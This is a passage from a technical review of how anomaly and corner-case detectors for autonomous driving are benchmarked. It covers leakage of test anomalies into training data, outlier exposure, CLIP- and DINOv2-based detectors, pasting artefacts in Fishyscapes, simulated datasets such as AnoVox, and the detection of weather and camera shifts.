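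An experiment outside driving shows how badly an overlap between training data and test anomalies can distort a result. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) audited a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the "unknown" class. The network had trained on memos, and memos were also in the data that defined "normal". The detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous item as stranger than a random normal one. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained, the same detector scored 0.911 on memos. Two simpler detectors rose from 0.555 and 0.634 to 0.937 and 0.924.

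Balachandran turned this symptom into a test that doesn't require retraining the network. The tester trains a simple classifier on the labels to separate the suspect class from the normal ones. If it succeeds almost perfectly while every detector that works without those labels scores below 0.65, the class has probably leaked into the training data. A class that is new but hard to detect is usually somewhat hard for the simple classifier to separate too. In image-classification settings where the answer was known, the test caught 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean settings.

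Testers of driving detectors would have to adapt the method because it judges whole images rather than patches of road. It also finds only classes that the detector treated as normal, so it would miss a cow that the detector had learned to flag.

### Training on borrowed anomalies

Many camera detectors are trained on substitutes for real anomalies, a technique called outlier exposure. Developers cut objects out of a general image collection such as COCO, paste them into road scenes and train the network to give them high anomaly scores. Some use whole images from the collection instead.

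Shoeb and colleagues collected results with and without this step. The lower two rows of the table come from their own experiment, in which they applied a simple uncertainty score to the DINOv2 network and then added outliers from COCO. All figures are in per cent.

| Detector and test | AP without outliers | AP with outliers | FPR95 without | FPR95 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA, SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | 87.9 | 95.1 | 3.33 | 0.08 |
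| Uncertainty score on DINOv2, SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | 42.7 | 81.5 | 4.27 | 0.99 |
| Uncertainty score on DINOv2, LostAndFound-NoKnown | 36.9 | 85.4 | 14.86 | 1.15 |

Training on outliers nearly doubles the weaker detector's average precision or raises it further. In Shoeb and colleagues' experiments, it also lowered accuracy on the known classes by 1.6 to 2.5 points. They ask whether objects are still truly unknown once a model has trained on outliers, and note that researchers have hardly studied how the choice of outliers affects the result.

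Whether this counts as leakage depends on the classes of the objects. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rule that training outliers must not share classes with test anomalies. This rule is easy to break with road benchmarks. The pasted anomalies in Fishyscapes Static include cats, cows, dogs, horses, sheep and sofas, all of which appear in COCO. A detector trained on COCO cut-outs has therefore seen these test classes unless its developers removed them. It has also been trained on pasted objects, and Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison partly because a detector might learn the traces of pasting.

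Benchmarks differ on whether they allow training on outlier data. AnoVox doesn't. OoDIS allows COCO but expects entrants not to train explicitly on the unknowns. Two columns in its results table show whether each method used outlier data and whether it used an extra pretrained network. UGainS, which used both, has an average precision of 25.2 for segmenting individual objects, compared with 13.7 for Mask2Anomaly, which used only outlier data, and 0.2 for U3HS, which used neither. The methods differ in other ways, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the data, but without the two columns readers might not consider that the data could have had an effect.

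Entrants can fix this with little work. They can compare the classes in their outlier training data with the test anomaly classes, remove any shared classes from the training outliers, and report the score with and without outlier training.

### Networks pretrained on web images

PixOOD trains without outlier data, and in Shoeb and colleagues' comparison it has the highest average precision of all published methods on LostAndFound-NoKnown, 85.1, ahead of every method that used outliers. But it takes its image features from DINOv2, which was trained without labels on a very large image collection. That collection very likely includes crates, which the test treats as anomalies when they are lost on the road, so PixOOD's result may not show that a detector can do without anomalies in its training data.

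The training data of vision-language models often includes the anomalous object together with its name. OpenAI trained CLIP, the best known of these models, on images and their captions from the web, so that matching images and texts end up close together in the network's internal space. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (Reichard, Brasch and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector called Clipomaly on CLIP. Clipomaly compares each part of a road image with the names of the 19 Cityscapes classes and marks the parts that match none of them clearly. It then picks a word for the marked region, either from a dictionary or with a second pretrained network that tags images, and segments the image again with that word added to the list. One of the words it has produced is "Indian elephant", so its pretraining data must have included elephants.

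Clipomaly reaches an average precision of 84.7 on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web images, compared with 82.4 for the next best method in the comparison. Reichard and colleagues list it under "No OoD Data" because they never trained it on images labelled as anomalies. They acknowledge that any information it has about anomalies comes indirectly from pretraining.

This usage has continued. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes its method as needing no anomaly data, and uses CLIP to filter out false alarms. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also builds on CLIP and reports the best results so far on RoadAnomaly, SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes.

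It is hard to say how much of this success comes from exposure to the test objects during training. When Reichard and colleagues replaced the tagging network with a dictionary, average precision fell from 84.7 to 76.5 on RoadAnomaly but barely changed on SegmentMeIfYouCan's validation images. Shoeb and colleagues report that another detector, UEM, performed better with DINOv2's features than with CLIP's, although CLIP had also learned from captions. That suggests exposure to named objects isn't the whole explanation. But neither comparison separates the effect of exposure to the test objects from the effect of using a better network. Separating them would require pretraining the same network twice, once with a class of test objects, such as cows, removed from the data.

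Language-model researchers can sometimes detect directly that test data leaked into training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers four public models and 20 benchmarks. Given one problem from a test set, a model wrote out the next four in order, including a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers then rescored the models without credit for the leaked examples they had detected. Image networks like CLIP and DINOv2 don't recite their training data, so a tester of road detectors has to search the pretraining images for the test anomalies, and OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's pretraining images.

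Unlike the memo leak, pretraining on an object needn't make it look normal, as long as the detector afterwards learns what is normal from the prescribed data alone. Balachandran's corrected models still started from networks that other people had pretrained, possibly on memos, and they detected memos well. With CLIP, having seen the object probably helps, because a network that can recognize cows is less likely to mistake one for a car.

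### Should pretraining disqualify a detector?

Schmidt and colleagues' definition of a corner case supports a strict answer because it excludes anything in the training data, including leaked anomalies. If CLIP's images count as training data, an elephant on the road is not a corner case for Clipomaly, and the detector's score on elephants measures how well it recognizes a familiar object. People test anomaly detectors largely to learn how they will handle objects nobody anticipated, and scores on familiar objects are poor evidence of that.

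The argument against banning pretrained networks is that a passenger needs the car to notice the elephant, however it learned to. A car maker would be foolish to discard a network that can recognize elephants just to keep an experiment controlled. A ban would also exclude many of the strongest camera detectors, leaving a ranking of systems that few people intend to use. Even AnoVox sets no rule for pretrained networks.

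The second argument is better for choosing a detector to put in a car, provided that the test objects resemble what the car will meet. But the score then shows little about how the detector handles novel objects, and the label "No OoD Data" in a results table could lead readers to think that it does. "No anomaly labels" would be more accurate. A tester who wants to measure how a web-trained detector handles novelty could build odd objects, since a home-made plywood shape is unlikely to be on the web.

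Training a detector on outliers from the test classes is harder to defend than using a pretrained model such as CLIP whose training data already includes them, because researchers can easily leave a class such as cows out of the cut-outs they use as outliers, whereas they can't remove elephants from a model that is already trained.

### Unlabelled anomalies in the test data

Even with clean training data, the test labels can be wrong. Bogdoll and colleagues cite DeepAccident, a benchmark of simulated crashes, as a case where the test data contain unlabelled anomalies. If a detector flags one of these, the detection counts as a false alarm. Suppose a test has 100 labelled anomalies, 20 unlabelled ones and a million normal items, and a perfect detector ranks all 120 anomalies above the normal items. When it flags all 120, only 83% of its alarms count as correct. The 20 false alarms barely change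 the false-alarm rate because there are so many normal items, so unlabelled anomalies mainly lower average precision.

Simulators produce such cases by themselves. In CARLA, cars sometimes hit pedestrians because the driving programs are imperfect. Bogdoll and colleagues therefore deleted scenarios with pedestrian collisions from AnoVox's test data. They also deleted scenarios with hard braking from the training data. They call both steps minor cleaning and don't give the threshold for hard braking or the number of deleted scenarios.

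AnoVox labels rerouted vehicles separately because they also depart from normal driving. But scoring that excludes these vehicles does not count real false alarms on them.

The simulated test data may still contain one unlabelled anomaly. The simulator's physics stay switched on, so the test car runs into the labelled statue or television in its lane, causing an unlabelled jolt to the camera. Normal training drives should contain nothing like this jolt, so a detector that predicts the next frame could reasonably flag the whole image. A simulator therefore needs an audit too, because even though its operators choose what to load, they don't control everything its traffic does.

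The opposite error, labelling a normal thing as an anomaly, is not limited to the children in Lost and Found. Balachandran cites a 2023 check of widely used test sets for image classifiers, which found that more than half the images in some sets showed objects of known classes.

### What a benchmark should disclose

The benchmark's makers can supply most of the following. The items on outliers and pretraining have to come from the entrants.

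- The exact list of training images, and how people searched them for anomalies: all of them, a random sample (and its size), or an automatic search with checks by hand.
- What the unlabelled and void regions of the training images contain.
- For each kind of test object, whether it or a close look-alike occurs in the training split.
- The classes in any outlier data, and the score without that data.
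- Every pretrained network in the detector, including taggers and filters, with whatever its makers have published about its training images.
- The frames or scenarios deleted from either split, with the rule for deleting them and the number.
- The regions and vehicles that the scoring ignores.

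## Testing with unknown objects

Most driving benchmarks use unknown objects as their anomalies. In this section, an unknown object is one outside the detector's list of classes. A network can dangerously mistake such an object for a known class. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave a segmentation network an image of a tiger, and it confidently labelled the tiger "person".

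Unknown objects are also the easiest anomalies to test with. A single image can show a crate on the road, and an annotator can outline the crate so that every pixel has a correct label. Fog has no outline to trace. Bogdoll and colleagues left bad-weather image collections out of their 2023 survey of anomaly datasets because the labels in those collections apply to whole scenes. Abnormal behaviour takes several frames to show and requires a driver willing to act it out.

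The tester still has to get the objects into the images. Every method has side effects, and a detector can sometimes score well by responding to these instead of to the object.

### Objects placed on a real road

Lost and Found, the first dataset to concentrate on small road hazards, has 2,104 labelled frames showing crates, toys and similar objects in housing areas, car parks and industrial areas. The labels cover only the objects and, coarsely, the road. Blum and colleagues relabelled some of the frames in full to test whether detectors can also distinguish the objects from buildings, which is harder than distinguishing a crate from smooth tarmac. The relabelled dataset, FS Lost and Found, has 100 public images and 275 hidden ones, taken at different locations.

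RoadObstacle21, one of the two datasets in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, has 327 test images from Germany and Switzerland. They show 31 kinds of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. At least three people reviewed each image's labels, which are private. Street Obstacle Sequences, from 2022, has 1,129 labelled frames with 13 kinds of object.

The tester controls the camera, the object and its position, but gets little variety. The 1,203 test images of Lost and Found show 13 scenes, and those of RoadObstacle21 show eight. The frames of Street Obstacle Sequences come from 20 videos, so many are nearly identical. A detector that misses one crate will probably miss it in dozens of frames, so a thousand images may amount to only a few dozen independent trials.

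Staging also needs a quiet road, as it did for STU, because nobody can safely put a sofa in front of moving traffic.

### Images from the web

Web searches give much more variety. RoadAnomaly21, the other dataset in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, has 100 test images, each of a different scene. It extends the older set of 60 web images and contains 26 kinds of anomaly, including elephants, boat trailers, tents and a piano.

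The tester doesn't choose the camera or its position. People presumably took many of these pictures because the object caught their attention, so the objects tend to be large. They fill 13.8% of all pixels in RoadAnomaly21, compared with 0.12% in RoadObstacle21, and in some images they take up 40%. A car needs to detect a cow well before it appears that large.

For a detector trained on Cityscapes, the images with unknown objects also come from a new camera and often a new country. The annotators partly addressed this by marking doubtful regions as void, along with background items such as mountains, water and street lights. This removes some unfair false alarms, but the rest of the street can still look different from Cityscapes.

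### Objects pasted into existing images

Pasting objects into labelled street images provides exact outlines of the objects, along with labels for the rest of the scene, with almost no effort. Fishyscapes Static has 1,000 hidden test images and 30 public ones. Its software cuts objects of 12 kinds out of Pascal VOC, a general image collection, and pastes them into Cityscapes validation images. Sizes and positions are random, except that mammals appear more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes more often in the upper half. WD-Pascal similarly pastes animals into WildDash driving images, but it has only 70 images. Some of its animals are incomplete, and their sizes are often unrealistic.

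In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) list unnatural edges, mismatched orientation and light from the wrong side among the signs that can reveal a pasted object. Software for detecting doctored photographs uses the same kind of evidence.

Fishyscapes itself shows how much this can matter. A third part of the benchmark, Fishyscapes Web, takes new objects from the web every three months so that developers can't tune a detector to a fixed list. Between the March and June 2019 versions, Blum and colleagues improved the blending by changing the colour adjustment and adding motion blur, depth-dependent blur, and a glow to imitate overexposure. The table gives each detector's average precision, in per cent, on both versions.

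| Detector | March 2019 | June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned feature density, several layers (minimum) | 78.9 | 41.9 |
| Learned feature density, one layer | 61.2 | 30.4 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 50.4 | 36.5 |
| Extra "void" class | 52.9 | 56.8 |
| Variation over repeated passes | 52.1 | 54.7 |
| Confidence in the predicted class | 17.7 | 17.8 |

The first three detectors compare a network's internal features for each part of the image with the features it produces for training images. All three got much worse, two of them losing about half their average precision, while the other three stayed level or improved slightly. The most likely explanation is that the feature-based detectors had been responding partly to the pasting. The objects also changed between the versions, but harder objects would probably have lowered the other three detectors' scores too.

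This also changed which detector performed best, from a feature-density method in March to the network with the extra "void" class in June. Anyone who relied on the March results would have chosen a detector that was good at finding paste marks.

More processing does not always make inserted objects look more realistic. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (2024) uses a generative model to paint objects into a scene, and also tests a second generative step meant to blend them in. In a human study, the second step made no significant difference in 71% of cases and made the image clearly less realistic in 25%, while participants preferred it in only 4%. In the examples, it garbled the lettering on a shop and on road signs. Those are normal parts of the picture, so the step added oddities that no label marks as anomalies.

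### How Fishyscapes checks for pasting artefacts

Fishyscapes has two controls against detectors that respond to the pasting, and they deal with different kinds of cheating.

The first alters the rest of the image. The original Cityscapes images are publicly available, so a program could find all the pasted objects by comparing each test image with its original and marking every pixel that differs, without having learned what a normal street looks like. Blum and colleagues therefore add artificial fog to the normal pixels of some images, which makes the whole background differ from the original. However, the pasted object stays clear while the street around it is foggy, and a detector could use that contrast to find the object.

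The second control is to paste in known objects. Since January 2020, some images in Fishyscapes Web have contained a pasted car, person, truck, bus, train or bicycle from Cityscapes instead of an anomaly. A detector should give a pasted car a low anomaly score. Bogdoll and colleagues explain in their survey that a detector that flags the car as readily as a pasted sofa is probably reacting to the pasting.

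Adding these objects made no difference to the feature-based detectors, which suggests that the better blending of June 2019 had already removed most of the cue. But the software places the anomalies at random and adjusts their colours to the new background, and it does neither for the known objects. A detector that responds to strange positions or to traces of the colour adjustment could therefore pass this control and still detect anomalies for the wrong reason.

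Comparing results with those on FS Lost and Found gives a further check, because its objects were physically on the road. The feature-density method that scored 78.9 in March 2019 scored 4.3 on that dataset. Pasting can explain only part of the gap, since the real objects are much smaller and the streets look different from those in Cityscapes.

### Ordinary classes treated as unknown

BDD-Anomaly and Vistas-NP use class exclusion, which involves no pasting. Nekrasov and colleagues describe it as a way to control the anomalies in both training and test data.

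Hendrycks and colleagues made BDD-Anomaly from BDD100K, a large collection of American driving images. They moved every image with a motorcycle, train or bicycle into the test set, which resulted in 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. An earlier version held out only motorcycles and trains and had 361 test images, so reported scores should specify the version. Trains contribute little to either version because BDD100K has only 180 of them, compared with 4,296 motorcycles and 10,229 bicycles.

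Vistas-NP is much larger, with 11,167 test images from several countries. Its anomalies are people, spread over four classes.

The objects in these datasets have real shadows, stand in real traffic and were photographed with the same cameras as the training images. But a bicycle is not an unusual object on the road. Three classes make a narrow test, since a detector could do well on bicycles and motorcycles but still miss sofas or deer. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* also reports labelling mistakes in BDD-Anomaly.

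Excluding a class can also change which kinds of streets appear in the training data. Streets without people are probably emptier than average and less often in town centres. A detector trained on the remaining images might flag a shopping street partly because the training data contained none, and scoring against the labels would count this as detecting the pedestrians. A tester could check for this with pictures of shopping streets taken early in the morning, when no people are there.

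### Unusual objects already in the recordings

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 images with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. The researchers accepted only novel objects that blocked or were about to block a possible path of the car. An object is novel if it belongs to none of the common classes or is an unusual example of one.

For nuScenes, as for KITTI, they went through the existing labels for uncommon objects by hand, which gave 134 images. The automatic search through ONCE had more steps:

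1. Software removed the lidar points on the ground, then grouped the remaining points into clusters. It put two neighbouring points in the same cluster if the angle between the laser beam and the line joining them was large enough, since a jump in depth makes that angle small.
2. It drew a box around each cluster in the camera image and dropped clusters that were very small or far away.
3. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes labelled the image, and the software dropped boxes that lay mostly on background such as buildings, fences or vegetation.
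4. An object detector trained on millions of similar scenes looked for common objects, and the software dropped the boxes that matched them.
5. People checked the roughly 10% of scenes that were left, and kept 1,057.

Each step that saves work also discards some anomalies. Removing the ground also removes tin cans and small branches, as Li and colleagues intended. A hay bale that the segmentation network misclassifies as vegetation would disappear in the third step. The fourth step leaves only objects that are hard for that particular object detector to detect, and probably for others like it.

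Most of the remaining objects are traffic cones and barriers. The images are real and the cameras are known, but a detector trained on ONCE may have learned cones as part of ordinary traffic. Less than a tenth of the objects are unusual members of common classes, such as an odd-looking cyclist. They meet CODA's novelty rule, but a detector that works from a class list should treat them as normal.

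CODA's labels are boxes in the camera image, even though the underlying data includes lidar. A box around a cyclist also contains a lot of road, so these labels suit object detectors better than methods that score every pixel.

### Objects rendered in a simulator

In 2019 Hendrycks and colleagues released the CAOS benchmark, which consists of two datasets, StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly. For StreetHazards, they rebuilt parts of the CARLA simulator to insert foreign 3D models into a street and render everything together. The 5,125 training images come from three simulated towns, the 1,031 validation images come from a fourth, and the 1,500 test images with anomalies come from two more.

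The 250 models include kangaroos, whales, pirate ships, bathtubs and a space shuttle. The team left out playground equipment and several kinds of tree because CARLA's own towns already contain them, which is a sensible check for leakage. They acknowledge that the objects' sizes and locations may be unrealistic. The test towns are also new to the detector, so an unfamiliar house front may raise its anomaly score too.

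CARLA-WildLife (2022) has 1,210 frames and 18 kinds of object, such as dogs, bags and traffic cones. It uses a newer graphics engine, and every object is on the road ahead. Its scenes contain no other vehicles and no people.

AnoVox has 178 objects in six groups and five sizes. Bogdoll and colleagues collected and prepared the models by hand.

| Group | Objects | Examples | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
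| Animal | 33 | Ape, cow | Automatic |
| Home | 53 | Old television, furniture, cardboard box | Automatic |
| Special | 67 | Statue, Pokémon figures | Automatic |
| Nature | 12 | Rocks, wood | By hand |
| Falling | 9 | Trees and a pillar that topple over | By hand |
| Airplane | 4 | Hot-air balloon | By hand |

The software picks positions for the 153 objects in the first three groups, scattered around the centres of the lanes on the car's route. It turns the traffic lights on the route green so that the car reaches the object within the scenario's 20 seconds. The other groups include large objects that need more room, so the team placed these by hand in a wide open area.

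The same engine renders AnoVox's objects, streets and training images, so a detector that responds only to a mismatch between two image sources should find nothing. This may be one reason RbA and REAL, the two detectors Bogdoll and colleagues tried, did so badly, although the small objects and the scoring method also made the test harder.

Rendering doesn't guarantee that the imported models look like CARLA's own. A statue from an outside library could have sharper textures or a coarser surface than the cars around it. The Fishyscapes control with known objects would also work here. One could import an ordinary car from the same library, put it in traffic and see whether the detector flags it.

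### Position, traffic and frames with nothing wrong

Bogdoll and colleagues criticize earlier datasets because their anomalies rarely appear in difficult traffic. If the road is otherwise empty, a detector can treat anything on it as an anomaly. In RoadObstacle21, for example, only the road and the objects it surrounds are evaluated. A program that marks everything except road as an anomaly would score very well there, but in traffic it would also flag every car ahead.

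For RoadObstacle21 this is partly deliberate. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* separates two tasks. In the anomaly task, which uses RoadAnomaly21, a detector has to find objects of unknown classes. In the obstacle task, it has to find anything on the road that a car can't drive over, known or unknown. Finding obstacles is useful in a car, but a good score on that task doesn't show that a detector can tell a strange object from an ordinary one. Testing that requires ordinary cars and pedestrians on the same stretch of road, labelled as normal.

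AnoVox includes such traffic, but its rerouting makes the remedy less effective. Because AnoVox keeps other vehicles off the car's direct path and out of the blocked lane, an object in the car's own lane will nearly always be the anomaly. A detector trained only on normal drives can't learn from the test data to treat any such object as an anomaly, but a developer who tunes a detector on AnoVox's anomaly scenarios might build in that rule by accident.

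Other datasets have the opposite problem, with anomalies in places that hardly matter for driving. According to the 2023 survey, most anomalies in StreetHazards are in such places, and most of those in CODA are at the side of the road, despite CODA's rule about blocking the car's path. RoadAnomaly21 has some in the sky. A detector could get a respectable score by finding these anomalies, even if it missed the obstacles on the road.

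Blum and colleagues scattered their objects widely so that almost any pixel could be anomalous, which stops a detector from succeeding by guessing the position. However, this also puts objects such as sofas in places where they would never appear. AnoVox places objects near lane centres, where they are much more relevant to a driver, but their positions are easier to guess. A tester can get most of both advantages by putting unknown and known objects in the same lane positions.

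The share of images with an anomaly also matters. Every image in RoadAnomaly21 and CODA contains at least one, and Blum and colleagues removed the images without objects from FS Lost and Found. Researchers can still use the normal pixels in such images to count false alarms per pixel, but not to measure how often a car would raise the alarm on an uneventful drive. A detector that returns one score per frame could flag every frame in RoadAnomaly21 without raising a false alarm.

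In AnoVox, a detector that reports an anomaly in every frame would be right in only 14.8% of camera frames, because the rest have no visible anomaly. For lidar the share is 74.8%, so the lidar data has far fewer ordinary frames. Both shares are far higher than in CODA's search of ONCE, which kept about one scene in a thousand.

### Known objects in strange places

A fallen tree blocks the road as effectively as a sofa, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* classifies it as an obstacle and not an anomaly, because "vegetation" is a known class. A detector that looks for unknown classes should therefore give the tree a low score.

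*SDAC* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset made with CARLA to test unknown objects separately from known objects in unusual positions. The dataset has 1,861 normal training images and two test sets. The Props set has 375 images with one to three unknown obstacles on the road, such as boxes and traffic cones. The Accident set has 297 images with an overturned vehicle and a person lying in the car's path. People and cars are known classes, but all the people in the training images are upright.

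The segmentation network DeepLabV3+ found upright people well. Its regions overlapped with the correct ones by 83.7% in normal test images and by 71.9% in rain and fog. For people lying in the road, the overlap was 2.1%. Some of the Accident images also show rain or fog, but weather explains little of this drop, because rain and fog alone lowered the overlap by only 11.8 percentage points. For cars, the overlap fell from 94.3% in normal images to 28.2% in the accident scenes, but it was even lower in rain and fog alone, at 15.4%, so the effect of turning a car over remains unknown.

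Gong and colleagues also retrained three object detectors with flipped and rotated images. Faster R-CNN's average precision on the people lying down rose from 0.2 to 21.7, while the other two detectors reached only about 7 and 6. Rotation puts something like a lying person into the training data, so it changes what the tester can count as abnormal.

This second kind of test needs nearly the opposite training data. A statue can serve as an unknown object only if the training set contains no statues. Testing a detector with a fallen tree requires a training set with plenty of trees standing where trees normally stand, and none lying across the road.

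The statue and the fallen tree also need different controls. For the statue, the natural control is a known object, such as a car, in the same spot, since a good detector should flag the statue but not the car. For the fallen tree, it is the same tree upright at the roadside. A detector that flags both trees treats trees in general as anomalous, while one that flags only the fallen tree is responding to its position or orientation. Testing an upright tree in the lane would show which of these matters, but this is easy in a simulator and impractical almost anywhere else.

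With most existing datasets, testers can't tell whether a detector is responding to an unknown object or to its unusual location, because the unknown objects are also in strange places. In AnoVox, for example, a television that is absent from the training data appears in the middle of a lane. If a detector flags it, the tester would also need to try a television on the pavement and a familiar object in the lane to find out which mattered.

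### What each source controls

| Source | Examples | What the tester controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged recording | Lost and Found, RoadObstacle21, Street Obstacle Sequences | Camera, object and position | Results in busy traffic, and in more than a few scenes |
| Web images | RoadAnomaly21 | Choice of object and scene | Effects of camera, viewpoint and object size; false alarms on ordinary drives |
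| Pasting | Fishyscapes Static, WD-Pascal | Object, position, size and background | Whether the detector responds to the object or to the pasting |
| Class exclusion | BDD-Anomaly, Vistas-NP | Which labelled classes appear in training | Results on objects that people would find strange; side effects of removing whole images |
| Void and uncommon labels | CODA-KITTI, CODA-nuScenes | Choice among objects already labelled | Whether similar objects remain in the training images |
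| Automatic search with human checks | CODA-ONCE | Rules for risk and novelty | Anomalies that the search missed; bias from the networks used in it |
| Simulation | StreetHazards, CARLA-WildLife, AnoVox | Object, position, light, traffic and training data | Whether imported models stand out; results on real roads |

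## Testing with domain shifts

When fog covers an ordinary street, an anomaly detector could flag the image because it differs from the training data, or it could ignore the fog and flag only unknown objects. The same choice arises at night, in a new country or with a different camera. The tester has to decide which behaviour is wanted before labelling any data, because a detector that does one perfectly will fail a test of the other.

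A test of shift detection needs a test set of familiar and shifted images, with each image labeled as one or the other, and it scores results per image. A test of object detection under a shift such as fog needs labels for the pixels of each unknown object, and it treats foggy road as normal. It also needs unknown objects in both clear and foggy images so that the tester can measure how much the pixel scores change between them.

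Whether fog should trigger an alarm depends on how well the rest of the car's software handles it. *LiDSeg* (2026) presents a segmentation network trained in progressively denser artificial fog. Its mean overlap with the correct regions is still about 74% in the densest fog, so there is little need for a car with that network to treat such fog as an emergency. An alarm is more useful if the car can respond to it. The system in *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) identifies the driving condition and switches to a segmentation model that suits it. It identified the condition correctly in every image of two night-time datasets, but because both contain only night images, this result doesn't show how often it would raise false alarms by day.

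One detector may struggle both to detect unknown objects and to cope with new conditions. In *Generalize or Detect?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) found that existing methods for training a network to detect unknown objects also made it overly uncertain about known objects in unfamiliar conditions. They also found that when a network was trained to cope with new conditions, it often overlooked unknown objects, sometimes more than a network without that training.

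### Flagging the shift

Schmidt and colleagues tested shift detection with Cityscapes as the normal data. They trained two segmentation networks on it, U3HS and Prior2Former (P2F), which both estimate their uncertainty about each pixel. The shifted images came from five datasets. Foggy Cityscapes and Rainy Cityscapes add artificial weather to Cityscapes images, while ACDC has real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night. The other two are the Indian Driving Dataset and A2D2, a German dataset that the researchers count as a minor change of domain.

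They compared two ways of getting one score per image. The feature-density method takes the internal features that U3HS computes across the image and averages each one, which leaves a single list of numbers, $Z'$. One version fits a mixture of bell-shaped curves to the lists for the training images and uses the density at $Z'$ as the score. The other uses the distance to the 50th-nearest training image:

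$$s = -\lVert Z' - Z_{(50)} \rVert^2$$

A low score means that few training images resemble the new one. The alternative simply averages the network's uncertainty over all pixels.

The table gives the results in per cent. FPR95 here counts wrongly flagged Cityscapes images instead of pixels. For AUROC, guessing gives 50.

| Shifted images | FPR95, feature density | AUROC, feature density | AUROC, average uncertainty of U3HS | AUROC, average uncertainty of P2F |
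|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.33 | 99.89 | 29.52 | 44.87 |
| A2D2 | 0.59 | 99.86 | 37.02 | 18.50 |
| Indian roads | 0.79 | 99.78 | 9.51 | 70.16 |
| Rainy Cityscapes | 4.53 | 99.07 | 44.58 | 49.65 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 64.11 | 84.50 | 50.22 | 66.01 |

These figures are for the bell-curve version. The nearest-neighbour version came within about two points on every set.

Average uncertainty did worse than guessing on most sets, so a network that locates unknown objects well doesn't necessarily detect domain shifts. Schmidt and colleagues explain that both networks estimate uncertainty to find small, compact unknown objects, and that averaging discards where in the image the uncertainty lies. This could explain scores near 50, but an AUROC of 9.51 means that U3HS was usually more certain about Indian streets than about the German ones it had trained on. Reversing the score wouldn't reliably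 fix this, because P2F's average uncertainty correctly rises on Indian roads but wrongly falls on A2D2.

Schmidt and colleagues also simulated sensor faults by adding noise or a white box to Cityscapes images. Detection improved steadily as the fault grew. The boxes they tested covered between 0.7% and 11.9% of the image. They left out smaller ones because the detector didn't catch them reliably, although a fault that small could still hide a distant pedestrian.

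### Is light fog a shift at all?

The 64.11% for foggy Cityscapes appears to combine three fog densities, since its AUROC is the average of the three in the next table. The densities are given as attenuation coefficients per metre and correspond to visibility of roughly 600, 300 and 150 metres. The last two columns give each network's mean overlap with the correct regions.

| Fog density | FPR95 | AUROC | Segmentation, P2F | Segmentation, U3HS |
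|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 84.25 | 67.81 | 75.79 | 58.81 |
| 0.01 | 44.82 | 87.21 | 73.64 | 56.18 |
| 0.02 | 6.96 | 98.50 | 68.49 | 51.89 |

Combining the fog densities makes the detector look poor at all of them. The detector has to catch 95% of all the foggy images with a single threshold, and the lightest fog largely determines that threshold because it is the hardest to detect.

Schmidt and colleagues argue that the misses in light fog are not really failures. Lightly fogged images still resemble the training data, so their probability isn't close to zero and they barely count as corner cases. They also argue that the fog that is hard to detect harms segmentation the least, citing correlations of 97% and 99% between FPR95 and the two networks' segmentation quality.

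The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. Each correlation rests on three points, and almost any three values that fall together will correlate strongly. The table has no row for clear weather, so it doesn't show how much the lightest fog lowers the scores. The reasoning could also become circular, because a tester could excuse any miss by declaring that the image was hardly shifted. Segmentation quality guards against this only if the tester decides beforehand how large a drop matters.

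Other detectors are better at detecting light fog. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, took image features from large pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, and modelled the density of those features in the training data. Their FPR95 is defined the opposite way, as the share of shifted images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of normal images. In the lightest fog they tested, the miss rate ranged from 36% to 92%, depending on the network and the density model. The weak result in light fog is therefore partly due to the features, and a better detector might have caught more of it.

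### Recognizing fog or recognizing a camera

The feature-density detector did best on ACDC, A2D2 and the Indian roads, all of which other teams recorded with other cameras. It did less well on the two sets made from Cityscapes images, where only the artificial weather is new. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that camera differences explain the slightly lower scores on Rainy Cityscapes. A detector that had learned only to recognize the Cityscapes camera would produce much the same pattern, so an FPR95 of 0.79% on the Indian roads doesn't show that the detector responded to anything specific to Indian roads. A new camera is still a domain shift that matters to a car maker.

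A test can control for a change of camera by including normal images from the new camera in the training data. For their ACDC test, Keser and colleagues added clear-weather ACDC images to the training data and put other clear-weather ACDC images among the normal test images. An image was then no longer unfamiliar just because it came from ACDC's camera. The best detectors still missed only 2% to 4% of the shifted images for fog, night and snow, but every detector missed at least 22% for rain.

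The two studies use different networks and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, ACDC as a whole, including its rain images, was the easiest set for Schmidt and colleagues' detector, while in the other study, which controlled for the camera, ACDC's rain was hard to detect. That control is incomplete because the normal test images still include Cityscapes pictures, none of which are shifted, so the camera remains a partial clue. Comparing only clear and rainy ACDC images would remove that clue.

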